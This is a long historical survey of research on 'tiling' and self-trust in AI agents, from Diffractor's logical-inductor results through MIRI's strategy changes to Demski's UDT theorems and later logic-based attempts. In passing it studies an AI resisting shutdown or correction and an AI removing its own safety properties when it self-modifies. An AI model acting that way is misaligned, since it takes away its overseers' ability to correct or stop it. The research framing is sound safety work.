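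Both rules compare the successor with the parent, so the parent does not have to prove that either agent is safe. People who believe that Peano arithmetic is sound can see that X is a winner, but X cannot use that argument. The model also has only one right answer about chocolate, whereas most real decisions involve weighing uncertain outcomes.

Payor returned to the same model in 2025 and changed what the program has to prove. In *Working through a small tiling result*, a program is good if it takes the chocolate and every successor it accepts is *provably* good. The program accepts a successor if and only if it finds a proof that the successor is good, so it can easily prove that it is good itself. Payor noted that LessWrong users had suggested the idea 13 years earlier, and that it is still brittle. For example, the program rejects a successor that accepts its own successors after proving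 only that a proof of their goodness exists.

### Two attempts to tile a logical inductor

In June 2018 the LessWrong user Diffractor published a tiling result for an agent that uses a logical inductor to make decisions. A collaborator had found the proof, and Diffractor explained why it was hard to extend.

The agent takes one of two actions each turn, and its utility depends on the whole infinite sequence of actions, with later ones mattering less and less. Each turn, it uses the inductor to estimate the utility of each action, assuming it will keep choosing by the same method afterwards, and takes the one with the higher estimate. Under certain assumptions, the agent learns to expect that it will do at least as well by choosing for itself as by handing its choices to another algorithm for a fixed number of turns.

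For one turn, this follows from the way the agent chooses. For two turns, the agent imagines that the other algorithm has already made the first choice. Tomorrow's version of the agent would then prefer its own second choice to the algorithm's. Today's expectations match what the agent expects to expect tomorrow, so today's version has the same preference. The same argument extends the result to more turns, one at a time.

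However, the agent must be able to work out the other algorithm's actions in advance. That algorithm cannot react to observations of the world, because the agent would have to simulate the world to predict its reactions. The proof therefore covers only the kind of successor that the Vingean principle excludes as too easy.

The number of turns also has to stay fixed. With ten turns there are 1,024 (2¹⁰) possible recent histories, and the agent must learn to judge its own choices correctly after each one. If the number of turns keeps growing, new histories may appear faster than the agent learns to handle the old ones. Diffractor compared the agent to someone who wants to swim to a distant island that keeps receding. The swimmer may be sure that anyone who kept swimming would get there, but stay on land for fear of giving up on the way.

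Another problem is that agents get no feedback about actions they don't take. If an agent wrongly believes that rewriting its code in some way would be disastrous, it will never make the change, so it will never find out that it was wrong.

Diffractor's second post, *Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)*, followed in August 2018. This time the agent chooses both an action and the program that will run next. It estimates the utility of each option on the supposition that it takes that option. Diffractor wanted to show that an agent that maximises expected utility would always choose another such agent as its successor, and made four assumptions:

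- *Consistent estimates.* The expected utility of "I take an action" equals that of the particular action the agent will take. An agent can fail this in a guessing game against a perfect predictor. If it imagines changing its choice while the prediction stays the same, it may expect to win half the time with either heads or tails, but never with "whatever I choose".
- *A fair environment.* The environment responds to what the agent does, and does not punish it for being a utility maximiser.
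- *Copying.* The agent can work out what any rival program would do next. Otherwise it might have a reason to become that program. If a fair environment rewards a complicated dance, for instance, an agent that is unsure of the moves may want to turn into a program that knows them.
- *Future trust.* If the agent supposes that some fact is true, the utility it expects equals the utility it expects its later self to estimate, given that fact.

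An agent with future trust cannot expect a rival program to be a strictly better successor than a utility maximiser. On the next turn, a maximiser could work out the rival's move and either copy it or do something better, so the later self would expect the maximiser to do at least as well. By future trust, the present agent must expect the same.

This argument covers only the next turn, so it avoids the swimmer's problem of trusting a long chain of later selves all at once. It also allows later versions to change their plans if they find something better. But the agent must still be able to compute what its rivals will do, so the result does not show that it would approve a successor too clever for it to copy.

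Diffractor was also dissatisfied with the proof because it uses exact equalities, whereas a logical inductor satisfies the corresponding relations only in the limit. The proof also fails if the agent sometimes acts at random, because such an agent does not always take the best action. But without random actions, the agent's estimates for actions it rarely takes can become nonsense. In 2013, a LessWrong reader had found the same problem with Christiano's probabilistic reflection.

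Diffractor did not know how the agent would handle the procrastination paradox, and also hoped to cover agents closer to updateless decision theory. Researchers later proposed modified inductors for such agents.

One commenter thought the fairness assumption was unnecessary because utility in the model depended only on actions. Diffractor replied that the environment could contain a built-in prediction of what a utility maximiser would do and reward any other action. The commenter accepted this but also objected to the assumption of future trust, since logical inductors do not become certain of every true sentence, even in the limit.

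Diffractor answered that the proof needed future trust only for facts the later self would already have settled, such as which action the agent had just taken. The commenter pointed out that the fact would have to be settled by that turn, not just eventually. Diffractor agreed, but had by then become less confident that future trust held for every supposition the agent might make.

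## How self-trust became part of embedded agency and lost its place at MIRI, 2016 to 2024

MIRI began moving researchers away from self-trust a few months before it released "Logical Induction". In May 2016, MIRI (2016) announced a second research agenda, on aligning advanced machine learning systems, led by Jessica Taylor. Taylor, LaVictoire and Critch planned to spend most of their time on it for at least a year. They made up half of MIRI's research team, and the other half continued with the 2014 agenda.

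Until then, MIRI had made no assumption about whether human-level AI would resemble existing machine learning systems. But progress in deep learning suggested that fairly simple methods based on neural networks could be very powerful, and MIRI wanted to know what would follow if such methods were enough. It also expected machine learning researchers to find this work easier to join than its work on logic.

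*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) surveyed eight problems, none of which was about how an agent could trust its successor. One was how a classifier could notice that its training data does not settle a new case. For example, a classifier that has seen tanks only on cloudy days and other scenes only on sunny days should ask a person about a picture of a tank in sunshine. Another was how to build a system with no incentive to prevent its own shutdown.

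In August, MIRI (2016) made Vingean reflection a lower priority for the year. It had seen no major theoretical advance on the topic since Fallenstein's parametric polymorphism in 2012. It also doubted that researchers would find more easy results until they understood logical uncertainty or decision theory better. The project to model HOL inside HOL was still running, but MIRI had mainly learned from it about the practical difficulties of implementation.

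This turned out to be too pessimistic. To MIRI's surprise, logical induction helped solve several open tiling problems that same year. Meanwhile, the areas targeted by the machine learning agenda made less progress than expected.

Every year MIRI predicted its progress in each area and later graded it from 1 ("limited") to 5 ("sizable"). The table's figures for Vingean reflection come from MIRI's *2018 research plans and predictions*, except the last grade, which comes from *2018 in review* (2019).

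| Year | Predicted progress | Actual progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 3 | 3 |
| 2016 | 1 | 4 |
| 2017 | 1 | 4 |
| 2018 | 2 | 1, for a broader category that included Vingean reflection |

These grades are MIRI's own, and each depends mostly on the year's largest result. The high grade for 2017 is hard to check because MIRI's *2017 in review* (2018) mentions significant progress on the tiling problem without naming a result.

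The topic did not regain its priority despite the good grades. According to MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy*, senior staff had come to think that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people in general reasoning, might arrive sooner than they had assumed. One reason was AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which within a few months had gone from losing to the weakest professionals to beating the best, without any large conceptual advance. If AGI was close, research had to produce useful results sooner. MIRI decided to explore some new directions and to keep the results private at first.

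The machine learning agenda did not last long either. MIRI found it harder to make progress on than its other agendas and scaled it back in 2017. The researchers working on it left for other projects.

### Agents inside the world

Garrabrant reorganised the 2014 agenda in 2017, and he and Demski published an introduction to the new version in 2018. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) explains the idea with two characters, Alexei and Emmy.

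AIXI and most other formal models describe an agent like Alexei, who is playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller. He can hold the whole game in his head, and he never has to think about himself because he is not in the game.

Emmy lives in the world she is trying to change. She has no fixed screen or controller, and the world is too big to fit in her head. She is made of the same material as everything around her, so she can alter herself and other things can alter her. Demski and Garrabrant call agents like Emmy *embedded*, and divide the difficulties they face into four areas:

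- *Decision theory:* how an agent can compare its options when its choice is just another fact about the world.
- *Embedded world-models:* how an agent can model a world much larger than itself.
- *Robust delegation:* how an agent can create a more capable successor or helper that reliably serves its goals.
- *Subsystem alignment:* how an agent can keep its own parts from working against each other. If an agent that wants to save the world sets up a part that only wants to make money, that part may propose profitable plans that destroy the world.

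Vingean reflection had been one of the four main topics of the 2014 agenda. In "Embedded Agency", it and tiling became one problem within robust delegation, which also covers how a successor can learn goals that its creator cannot state exactly, and how to get it to accept corrections. The section on Vingean reflection is short and contains no new construction. Most of the chapter on delegation is about what happens when a successor optimises an imperfect description of what its creator wants.

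### Where the need for self-trust comes from

The 2013 tiling agents paper already required an agent to treat itself as part of the world. Demski and Garrabrant went further, arguing that an agent needs self-trust because it is smaller than the world.

In standard Bayesian learning, an agent starts with a large collection of hypotheses, each a complete description of how the world might be. It assigns each one a probability and rules some out as it makes observations. Such an agent does not work against itself, because its decisions on Monday fit with those it will make on Tuesday. But Emmy is too small to hold even one complete and correct description of the world. She has to learn in some other way, and then nothing guarantees that her later self will pursue her present goals.

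This makes self-trust a problem for any agent that learns over a long time, even if it doesn't rewrite its code or reason by proof. As in Fallenstein and Soares's 2014 model, there is no sharp distinction between building a successor and continuing to exist.

Fallenstein and Soares had already objected that the standard theory of rational choice does not allow for trusting a later self whose decisions one cannot predict. People trust their later selves in this way all the time. For example, someone driving to an unfamiliar city might plan the route and rely on working out the rest when they arrive.

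Updateless decision theory has a related difficulty because it requires the agent to choose in advance how it will react to every possible observation. With two actions and ten possible observations, the agent has 1,024 (2¹⁰) plans to compare, whereas an agent that waits for its observation compares only two actions. The earlier version of the agent, which knows less and may be less capable, therefore has to do the larger calculation.

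Demski and Garrabrant still held that a theory of self-trust has to avoid two problems, the Löbian obstacle and the procrastination paradox. They noted that existing results covered only limited kinds of agent, such as those that accept any action that is good enough.

### Connections with the other parts

Löb's theorem also causes trouble in decision theory. In one of Demski and Garrabrant's examples, an agent that wants as much money as possible can take either $5 or $10. It looks for proofs of statements of the form "if I take the $5, I get *x*, and if I take the $10, I get *y*". If it finds one in which *x* is larger than *y*, it takes the $5, and otherwise it takes the $10. The trouble comes from the statement P, "if I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get nothing".

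1. Suppose that P is provable. Given enough time, the agent finds a proof and takes the $5.
2. The first half of P is then true. So is the second half, because the agent does not take the $10, and in logic an "if ... then" statement with a false condition counts as true.
3. The agent's theory can follow this argument, so it proves "if P is provable, then P".
4. By Löb's theorem, the theory proves P. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

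The agent rejects the $10 because it can prove that it will not take the $10. This problem matters for self-trust because a planning agent has to consider what would follow from each action its later self might choose. Demski and Garrabrant therefore expected that solving either problem would require attention to the other.

Researchers also used tiling to test safety proposals that did not involve proof. Taylor had suggested in 2015 that an AI could avoid extreme actions by optimising less hard. Her *quantilizer* starts from a range of actions that people consider safe on average, ranks them by how good they appear, and picks one at random from, say, the top 1%. This limits the damage from a faulty ranking, because the average overrating in the top 1% can be at most 100 times the average across the whole range. Demski and Garrabrant thought a quantilizer was unlikely to tile, because it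 has no particular reason to build successors that also choose at random, or to keep this rule when it modifies itself.

### Why the framing changed

Demski and Garrabrant call their framework "largely a refactoring" of the 2014 agenda, which listed things that would be useful to know for aligning AI. They preferred to present "a central mystery about how the universe works", with smaller mysteries as ways to approach it.

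Demski and Garrabrant thought that the practical framing had misled readers into looking for a direct link between each research problem and some failure of a real AI system, as though MIRI expected future AI to be written in formal logic. The actual concern was that the usual concepts of agency do not apply to agents inside the world, so developers who still relied on those concepts when they built very powerful systems would not properly understand what they were building. The two compared their work to science rather than engineering. They believed that curiosity leads researchers to re-examine their assumptions, while a practical goal can push them to build on weak ones to reach an answer.

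This is a reasonable reply to the objection, common since 2013, that real AI systems will not act on proofs. It is a weaker reply to Open Philanthropy's doubt that the research would reduce risk as much as other work. Demski and Garrabrant acknowledged that the arguments about whether AI needs such insights were long, but did not go into them.

### Research that MIRI did not publish

*2018 Update* (Soares, 2018), published on 22 November 2018, gave the first extended account of the research directions that MIRI had begun to explore the year before. These directions came from ideas by Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Soares. One aim was to find an alternative to gradient descent, the method that trains neural networks by many small adjustments, as a basis for AI that people could understand from the start. The work involved a lot of programming, so MIRI could use good engineers from many backgrounds,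 whereas its earlier research had needed a rare kind of mathematician.

Soares wrote that embedded agency remained a major focus alongside the new work. MIRI was still hiring for it, but much more slowly than for the new directions (MIRI, 2018).

MIRI also began keeping most of its results private by default. Soares was in a hurry, and thought explaining half-formed ideas to outsiders took time and helped them little. He also worried that an insight about alignment could help others build more powerful AI. An insight might resemble interval arithmetic, which uses upper and lower bounds to make calculations more reliable but no faster, or it might resemble probability theory, which eventually contributed to modern image recognition. He did not think anyone could tell which in advance. MIRI researchers had also reported thinking more freely when they knew their ideas would stay private. Soares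 accepted that the policy would make it harder to recruit people, raise money and get useful criticism.

The policy directly affected the history of tiling. Soares reported that while working on the new directions he had come across a solution to the original tiling problem. He promised a paper "soon", then added "or, at least, eventually", because he no longer spent much time writing papers. A few days later, MIRI's fundraising appeal described its other recent results, including one about tiling, as relatively small compared with this one. In May 2019, MIRI still listed the paper as forthcoming. Neither MIRI's December 2020 strategy report nor LessWrong's index of posts on tiling mentions it. Without a published proof, people outside MIRI could not judge whether the problem had been solved or build on the solution.

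The smaller result was Sam Eisenstat's proof about agents that use a logical inductor. Diffractor had published the proof in June 2018. MIRI called it perhaps its most significant public result of the year in robust delegation, but rated its overall progress in that area as limited.

Two years later, in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (21 December 2020), Soares wrote that the project to pursue the new directions had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. He did not know whether it failed because of how they had carried it out, the difficulty of the subject or the underlying theory. They were also moving too slowly, given how soon they thought AGI might arrive. Some staff left, and others tried to rescue the work or turned to new experiments.

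This verdict applied to the unpublished directions, not to embedded agency, on which MIRI had continued to publish. MIRI named two lines of work as its most interesting public research of 2020. In Garrabrant's *Cartesian frames*, the boundary between an agent and its environment depends on how one divides up a situation. Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel's *infra-Bayesianism* is a theory of how to reason when the true description of the world may not be among one's hypotheses. Kosoy hoped that it would apply to self-reference, among many other problems. Tiling does not appear in the report.

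### The turn to policy and communications

MIRI reconsidered its strategy in 2021 and 2022 and, as MIRI (2024) later put it, scaled back its ambitions for alignment research. Lack of money does not explain the change, since MIRI spent between $5.4 million and $7.7 million a year from 2019 to 2023 and had not held a formal fundraiser since 2019.

In January 2024, the *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* announced a shift towards policy and communications. MIRI now considered it very unlikely that technical research would make AI safe in time. One reader agreed and concluded that if alignment research could not go faster, AI development had to slow down. The reader also wondered whether people MIRI had hired for their technical skill could do policy and communications work. By the end of the year, MIRI was planning to hire more communications specialists and researchers in technical governance,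 which studies how governments could monitor and restrict AI.

MIRI's stated reason concerned technical alignment research in general. In its strategy statements from these years, MIRI did not assess tiling in particular or announce an end to that work. Its last specific decision about the topic was in 2016, when it gave Vingean reflection a lower priority. Public work had nonetheless almost stopped. LessWrong's index of posts on tiling lists only one between August 2018 and August 2024, from March 2023.

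In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (8 August 2024), Demski reported that MIRI had eliminated its agent foundations team as part of the change of strategy. He had been out of a job for a little over a month. Several people inside and outside MIRI had advised him to continue with roughly the same research, and he intended to. He called his main research "the Tiling Agents program" and described its question as when one intelligence can trust another. He wanted to find conditions under which AI systems would preserve their safety-relevant properties when they modify themselves, and under which people could justifiably trust AI.

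A reader asked Demski whether tiling meant something like high-fidelity copying. Demski answered that an AI might change almost everything about itself and preserve only the properties that matter for safety.

Demski also disagreed with Soares's 2018 case for secrecy. He accepted that some work, such as research that could make AI dangerously capable, should stay private. But secret research gets less feedback, and he thought this had slowed MIRI down considerably. There had always been an idea at MIRI that something would happen if the researchers found a good enough result, but he was never sure what. He planned to publish more of his work and open more of his research calls to the public.

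## New tiling theorems for agents that maximise expected utility, 2024 to 2026

Less than three months after announcing that he had left MIRI, Demski asked for help with the tiling problem. In *Seeking Collaborators* (1 November 2024), he offered to mentor volunteers through AI Safety Camp, a part-time research programme. They would look for decision theories inspired by UDT and try to prove that agents using them tile. Demski now counted a set of properties as tiling if an agent that has them, and whose successor has them too, will not make changes that remove them. He gave four reasons for studying this:

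- *AI trusting AI.* Designers want an AI to keep its safety properties when it gets the chance to modify itself. If it would remove them, its designers are in effect fighting it and must never give it that chance.
- *Humans trusting AI.* The same theory might show when people can justifiably trust an AI system, and so what to aim for in building one.
- *AI trusting humans.* An AI that trusts people in this sense has no wish to interfere when they decide to correct it or shut it down.
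- *Consistency as a test of rationality.* If a decision theory recommends switching to a different one, something is wrong with it. Most existing theories fail this test.

Volunteers on the project would work ten hours a week from January to April 2025, and Demski had no funding for it. He knew of no one else who was still working on tiling. He thought one reason was that many researchers expected powerful AI soon, while tiling results were far from yielding practical advice. Four people joined him. He later obtained funding for 2025 and 2026 (Demski, 2026, *Understanding Trust: Project Update*).

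Demski had also given up on the approach that began with Löb's theorem. A reader asked whether it would be easier to assume that the top level of an AI's learning algorithm never changes, an idea that critics of the tiling work had raised since 2011. Demski answered that probabilistic agents seemed able to tile without the suspicious-looking tricks that proof-based agents needed. He no longer wanted an agent to prove that each of its actions was safe. He preferred to prove that a whole system has some safety property and keeps it under reasonable assumptions, and then check what happens when those assumptions are slightly wrong.

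### Updateless agents and two buttons

The first results appeared in March 2025 in *Understanding Trust*, which Demski had drafted in 2024 and finished with two of the volunteers, Norman Hsia and Paul Rapoport. In the paper, one agent trusts another if it would not prefer to modify the other, given the opportunity. The second agent may be the first one's later self. The definition depends only on what the first agent wants given its own beliefs, so an agent can trust its successor even when its beliefs about that successor are wrong.

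They chose UDT because it removes a common reason for self-modification. Suppose Omega, a perfect predictor, flips a fair coin. On heads, Omega asks the agent for $10. On tails, Omega pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid the $10 on heads. An ordinary agent that sees heads refuses, since paying can only lose it money. But before the flip, the same agent would have wanted to become one that pays, because such agents gain $45 on average. A UDT agent already pays, so it has no need to change itself. The three knew of no published tiling theorem for UDT.

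Dai had devised two versions of the theory. Let π be the agent's policy, *u* its utility, and E the expected value according to the beliefs it held before observing anything.

- *UDT 1.0* chooses one response at a time. When the agent observes *o*, it takes the action *a* with the highest E(*u* | π(*o*) = *a*).
- *UDT 1.1* chooses all its responses together. It adopts the policy *p* with the highest E(*u* | π = *p*).

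Dai introduced the second version because the first can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose an agent must press a red or a green button. Someone then erases its memory of the choice, tells it that this is the second round, and asks it to choose again. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise.

If a UDT 1.0 agent believes there is a 90% chance that its other choice is red, whatever it does now, pressing red is worth 0.9 × $5 = $4.50 and pressing green is worth 0.1 × $10 = $1, so it presses red. If it reasons this way in both rounds, it gets $5 when it could have had $10. A UDT 1.1 agent compares the four possible policies and presses green twice.

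### The first two theorems

In the paper's model, a self-modifying action forces the agent to respond in a particular way to some other observation. For every such action, there is another that looks the same to an observer but leaves the agent unmodified. For example, a robot could rewire its circuits with a soldering iron, or it could hold the iron and only pretend to.

Every policy that includes self-modification therefore has an *effective policy* that looks the same from the outside but does not self-modify. It replaces each self-modifying action with its lookalike and includes the forced responses from the start.

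The first theorem needs one assumption, *Policy Fairness*, under which policies with the same effective policy have the same expected utility. An agent's expected utility can therefore depend on whether it walks east, but not on the kind of processor it runs on. Some assumption like this is necessary, because an environment could otherwise give agents lower utility simply for tiling.

*Theorem 1. Under Policy Fairness, UDT 1.1 does not strictly prefer any self-modifying policy.*

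The proof is short:

1. Take any self-modifying policy. Its effective policy contains no self-modification.
2. By Policy Fairness, the two have the same expected utility.
3. So no self-modifying policy is better than every policy without self-modification.

Demski and his co-authors were not satisfied with this result, because a UDT 1.1 agent works out all its responses in one calculation and so has no later self whose judgement it must trust. The Vingean principle rules out such agents because a powerful agent cannot plan its response to every situation in advance.

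UDT 1.0 is more realistic in this respect, because the agent is uncertain about its other responses, but the agent may have a reason to modify itself. The agent that expects to press red twice would do better if it could press green now and rewire itself to press green the other time too. The second theorem excludes such cases with an assumption called *Policy Coordination*. Under this assumption, if some policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, each action in that policy must look at least as good to the agent as the one it takes in the same situation. The two-button example violates this assumption because pressing green twice is the better policy, yet each green press looks worse to the agent than a red one.

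*Theorem 2. If Policy Fairness and Policy Coordination both hold, a UDT 1.0 agent never strictly prefers to modify itself.*

1. Suppose that in some situation the agent strictly prefers a self-modifying action to all the others, and therefore takes it.
2. By Policy Fairness, the agent's effective policy is exactly as good overall as its actual policy.
3. By Policy Coordination, the action that the effective policy recommends in this situation looks at least as good as the self-modifying one.
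4. The recommended action is not self-modifying, which contradicts the first line.

This theorem covers an agent with separate decisions. Its main assumption is that the agent considers its own decisions good, and the agent trusts itself only because of this assumption. Demski and his co-authors called the assumption bold and unjustifiable. They wanted the agent to conclude that its decisions are good by reasoning about how it makes them.

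### The third theorem

The third theorem replaces these two assumptions with five narrower ones. In an example that illustrates them, a robot can solder its circuits on Monday so that it will press the green button on Tuesday.

- *Limited Self-Modification.* Each self-modifying action fixes the response to exactly one other observation, and that response cannot itself be a self-modification. The robot can make itself press green on Tuesday, but it cannot make itself solder again.
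- *Fine-Grained Fairness.* Soldering has the same expected utility as pretending to solder, supposing that the robot presses green on Tuesday anyway.
- *Faith in Joint Argmax.* Among all combinations of a Monday action and a Tuesday action, one has the highest expected utility. Suppose the robot assumes only that on Tuesday it will do its part of the best combination, whatever that is. With the right action on Monday, it must then expect at least as much utility as the best combination offers.
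- *Action Coordination.* The robot is certain that the Tuesday action that looks best on its own is also part of the best combination.
- *Knowledge of Decision Procedure.* The robot is certain that on Tuesday it will take whichever action looks best on its own, although it need not know which action that is.

*Theorem 3. Under these five assumptions, UDT 1.0 does not strictly prefer any self-modifying action.*

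The proof starts with the value of soldering and replaces it, step by step, with something at least as good:

1. By Limited Self-Modification, soldering changes only one response. By Fine-Grained Fairness, it is worth as much as pretending to solder on Monday and pressing green on Tuesday.
2. Pretending is not a self-modification. So this is worth no more than the best Monday action of that kind, followed by pressing green on Tuesday.
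3. Green may not be the best choice for Tuesday. So this in turn is worth no more than the best combination of actions for the two days.
4. By Faith in Joint Argmax, the robot expects at least as much if it knows only that its Tuesday action will come from the best combination.
5. By Action Coordination, that is the action that will look best on its own on Tuesday.
6. By Knowledge of Decision Procedure, the robot is already sure that it will take that action. The supposition about Tuesday therefore adds nothing, and what remains is the value of the best Monday action without self-modification.

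Soldering is therefore never strictly better than leaving the circuits alone. As the Vingean principle requires, the robot reaches this conclusion without working out which button it will press on Tuesday.

The fourth step plays the same role as the soundness schema in the example of the two registers. In that example, the parent had to assume that whatever its successor proved was true, while here the robot has to assume that whatever its later self chooses will be as good as the best choice. Löb's theorem does not rule out the robot's assumption, but the assumption may still be unreasonable.

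Demski and his co-authors considered the assumption too strong. They compared it to knowing how good one's next chess move will be before knowing what the move is. The robot need not predict its action, but it must estimate the action's value as well as if it could, which comes close to violating the Vingean principle.

A robot that is far too confident in its later self satisfies the assumption more easily than a careful one does. The theorem therefore describes when an agent will choose not to modify itself, but not whether that choice is right.

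The limits on self-modification are also severe. Real changes to a program would affect many responses at once and could lead to further changes. Demski and his co-authors expected that later theorems could relax the limits but not remove them for agents that learn. An agent cannot learn from experience whether a permanent change to itself was a good idea, because most of the consequences are always still to come.

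Finally, the proof needs an agent that can assign probabilities to statements about its own probabilities. Christiano's probabilistic reflection allows this without contradiction, but no computer can run it. Reflective oracles have a similar drawback, because they let an agent foresee the result of any computation, including its own. An agent that can foresee everything its successor will do can easily trust it.

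### A plan for agents with limited computing power

Demski and his co-authors therefore wanted to base the next theorem on logical induction. In 2023, Demski and Martín Soto had developed a version of UDT for agents that use logical induction, but it was not very good, and the work did not produce a tiling theorem. *Understanding Trust* describes several obstacles.

One problem is that UDT relies on the agent's earliest beliefs. A logical inductor's early prices can be almost anything, because it has done little computation by then. An agent that acts on commitments it would have made at that stage is relying on nearly arbitrary beliefs.

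A variation on Omega's game suggests a solution. The coin now has an unknown bias, and Omega lets the agent watch a few flips first. If Omega predicts what the agent would do after seeing those particular flips, the agent should estimate the bias from them and pay if the probability of heads is less than 10/11. If Omega instead averages over all the flips the agent could have seen, the agent should pay regardless of what it saw, because the coin is fair on average.

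UDT 1.1 thus uses evidence unless it has a reason not to. Demski and his co-authors wanted an agent to treat the results of its own calculations the same way, so that its poor early beliefs would do less damage. Demski had separately supported a compromise called open-minded updatelessness. LessWrong's *Open-Minded Updatelessness* says this lets an agent change some of its probabilities without fully updating on the evidence.

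It is also unclear what counts as an observation when an agent learns something by thinking. The paper proposes treating the agent's complete list of beliefs as the observation. But on any given day, a logical inductor assigns probabilities to only finitely many sentences, and a sentence that listed all those probabilities would be much longer than any of those sentences, so the inductor would assign no probability to its own observations.

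Eisenstat suggested a remedy in unpublished work that the paper describes in an appendix. His *Bayesian logical induction* adds rules for the long sentences, so that one can interpret each change in the inductor's prices as ordinary learning from an observation. UDT also needs the inductor to have sensible beliefs about what would follow from each possible response, so the paper suggests two more rules. The expected values of two quantities should add up to the expected value of their sum, and an inductor that believes a general statement should believe each instance to the same degree, including instances too long for it to have a price. Demski and his co-authors conjectured that some version of these rules would be enough for UDT 1.0 to tile, but had no proof.

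### Learning to trust

Later work tried to replace the strongest assumption of Theorem 3 with learning. *Tiling Without Omniscience: Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* first allows the agent's faith in its later self to be slightly too low. If the agent underestimates the value of its later choice by ten cents, the rest of the proof does not enlarge the error, so self-modification can look at most ten cents better than the best alternative.

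The paper next argues that the average of such errors approaches zero if the agent faces the same pair of decisions repeatedly and tests its hypotheses. In each round, different hypotheses recommend a pair of actions and predict a reward, and the agent compares these predictions with the reward it receives.

The first version of the argument still restricts how the agent's two decisions may depend on each other. The agent can avoid this restriction by exploring, committing to try every combination of actions again and again, though less and less often. It can learn the value of an irreversible self-modification without carrying one out, because Fine-Grained Fairness makes pretending to solder and then pressing green just as informative.

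This removes the need to know the value of a choice in advance, but a result about average error is weak protection when one mistake can be permanent. The average can approach zero even if the agent badly misjudges itself in a few early rounds, and an agent that rewrites itself in one of those rounds may not get another round. The exploration argument also does not apply to agents that decide only once.

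*Tiling Without Omniscience* still assumes that each self-modification changes only one response. It also assumes that parent and successor share a single inductor, and a central part of the proof would need rewriting if the successor had its own. The theorem therefore covers an agent that leaves its own code unchanged, but not a parent that builds a separate machine.

### From self-trust to trust between reasoners

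Demski's follow-up, *Communication & Trust* (2025), addresses a different weakness of the first paper, which treated self-modification as a special kind of action that always works. In reality, almost any action might damage or alter the computer an agent runs on, so in the new paper the agent assigns every action some chance of disrupting its computation. Demski called the paper an incremental improvement in his project update. It also comes closer to the naturalistic principle of 2013, under which agents should treat their own code like any other part of the world.

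At a conference at Carnegie Mellon University, Garrabrant suggested improving the theorems by letting different instances of a UDT agent communicate. In his *Communication & Trust Writing Notes* (October 2025), Demski recalls that he soon felt sure some proof along these lines should work. His first informal sketch was wrong, and he discarded several formal drafts. Anthropic had just released Claude 4, so he used the work to test how much a language model could help with the details.

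In 2025, Demski considered AI models worse than useless for tiling research, because they produced answers that looked good at the expense of being correct. He thought AI could be useful if it were less inclined to invent false proofs. AI has since become much better at mathematics. In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a major open problem about how hard it is to find approximate solutions. Scott Aaronson noted that month in "The Mathocalypse" that the proof came with a version for the proof checker Lean, which rejects invented steps. In November 2026, AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis.

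This largely answers Demski's complaint about false proofs. It helps less with the other half of the work, which he described as finding the right concepts and stating them formally. The proof of Theorem 3 takes only six steps, and the hard part is finding assumptions that a real agent could satisfy. A proof checker can confirm that the conclusion follows from Faith in Joint Argmax, but it can't establish whether that assumption is justified.

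By 2026 Demski had moved away from perfecting decision theory. MATS's *Abram Demski*, which describes a research stream he offered through that mentoring programme for AI safety researchers, explains that he wanted a model closer to what happens at leading AI companies. The model has two logical inductors that update on evidence in the usual way, one representing human progress in science and philosophy and the other representing the progress of AI. Demski asks when one should trust the other.

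The self-trust theorem of 2016 does not answer this question, because it concerns a single inductor on two days. The later prices develop from the earlier ones and face the same traders. Two separate inductors have no such connection, and they may not divide the world into the same concepts. Demski was most hopeful that *condensation*, Eisenstat's theory of concepts, would address this second difficulty. He has posed the question about two inductors but has not yet published an answer.

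### Two more attempts with logic

Some people, including Payor, still worked on agents that reason logically. Payor's chocolate-loving program can approve itself because it requires a good program's successors only to be *provably* good.

*Working through a small tiling result* also offers an explanation of why this succeeds where the obvious rule fails. The obvious rule requires the program to prove today, in a proof of some fixed length, that all later proofs are correct, however long they are. Payor's program only has to prove that whenever it accepts a successor, a proof that the successor is good will exist. This follows from its own code.

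Payor showed that the new program accepts the old program and every successor that the old one would have accepted. A reader worried that the definition of "good" was circular and might have many solutions, so that programs based on different solutions would distrust one another. The reader withdrew the objection because Löb's theorem implies that all the solutions are provably equivalent.

The program still cannot assume that whatever its theory proves is true. It can establish that its successors are provably good, but it would need that assumption to conclude that they will take the chocolate. People outside the system can make the assumption at every link in the chain. Payor regarded the rule as a trick tailored to one problem and thought that a better theory of self-knowledge should make it unnecessary.

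Seth Ahrenbach's *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* proposes two logics in which an agent can know something without knowing that it knows it. This drops a principle that the proof of Löb's theorem needs. Both logics keep the axiom that whatever an agent knows is true.

Both logics restrict belief instead. In the stronger one, an agent may believe something only if its beliefs allow that it knows it. In the weaker one, its knowledge must allow this. Neither logic requires the agent to believe that all its beliefs amount to knowledge. Ahrenbach considered such a belief overconfident, and requiring it would make Löb's theorem apply again. An agent that acts on proofs in arithmetic cannot use this solution, because provability in arithmetic always satisfies the missing principle.

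The logics block the usual proof of Löb's theorem, but a simpler paradox still makes them inconsistent if they include the self-referential sentences that Ahrenbach wanted to allow. The paradox uses a sentence G, defined as "the agent does not know G".

1. If the agent knows G, then G is true, so the agent does not know G. It follows that the agent does not know G.
2. This is exactly what G states, so the logic proves G.
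3. Both logics have a rule that the agent knows everything the logic proves. So the agent knows G, which contradicts the first line.

Logicians call this the knower paradox. Its derivation does not use the principle Ahrenbach removed, so a working version of these logics would also have to weaken the axiom that knowledge is true or the rule that the agent knows every theorem.

### Self-improving systems in 2026

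By 2026, AI systems built around language models were rewriting their own prompts, tools and code, and researchers had begun to study which changes such systems should accept. Some researchers treat the 2013 result as a limit to work around. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) cites the tiling agents paper for the claim that no consistent system can fully certify its successor. The paper's design therefore requires only approximate trust in a successor over a limited period.

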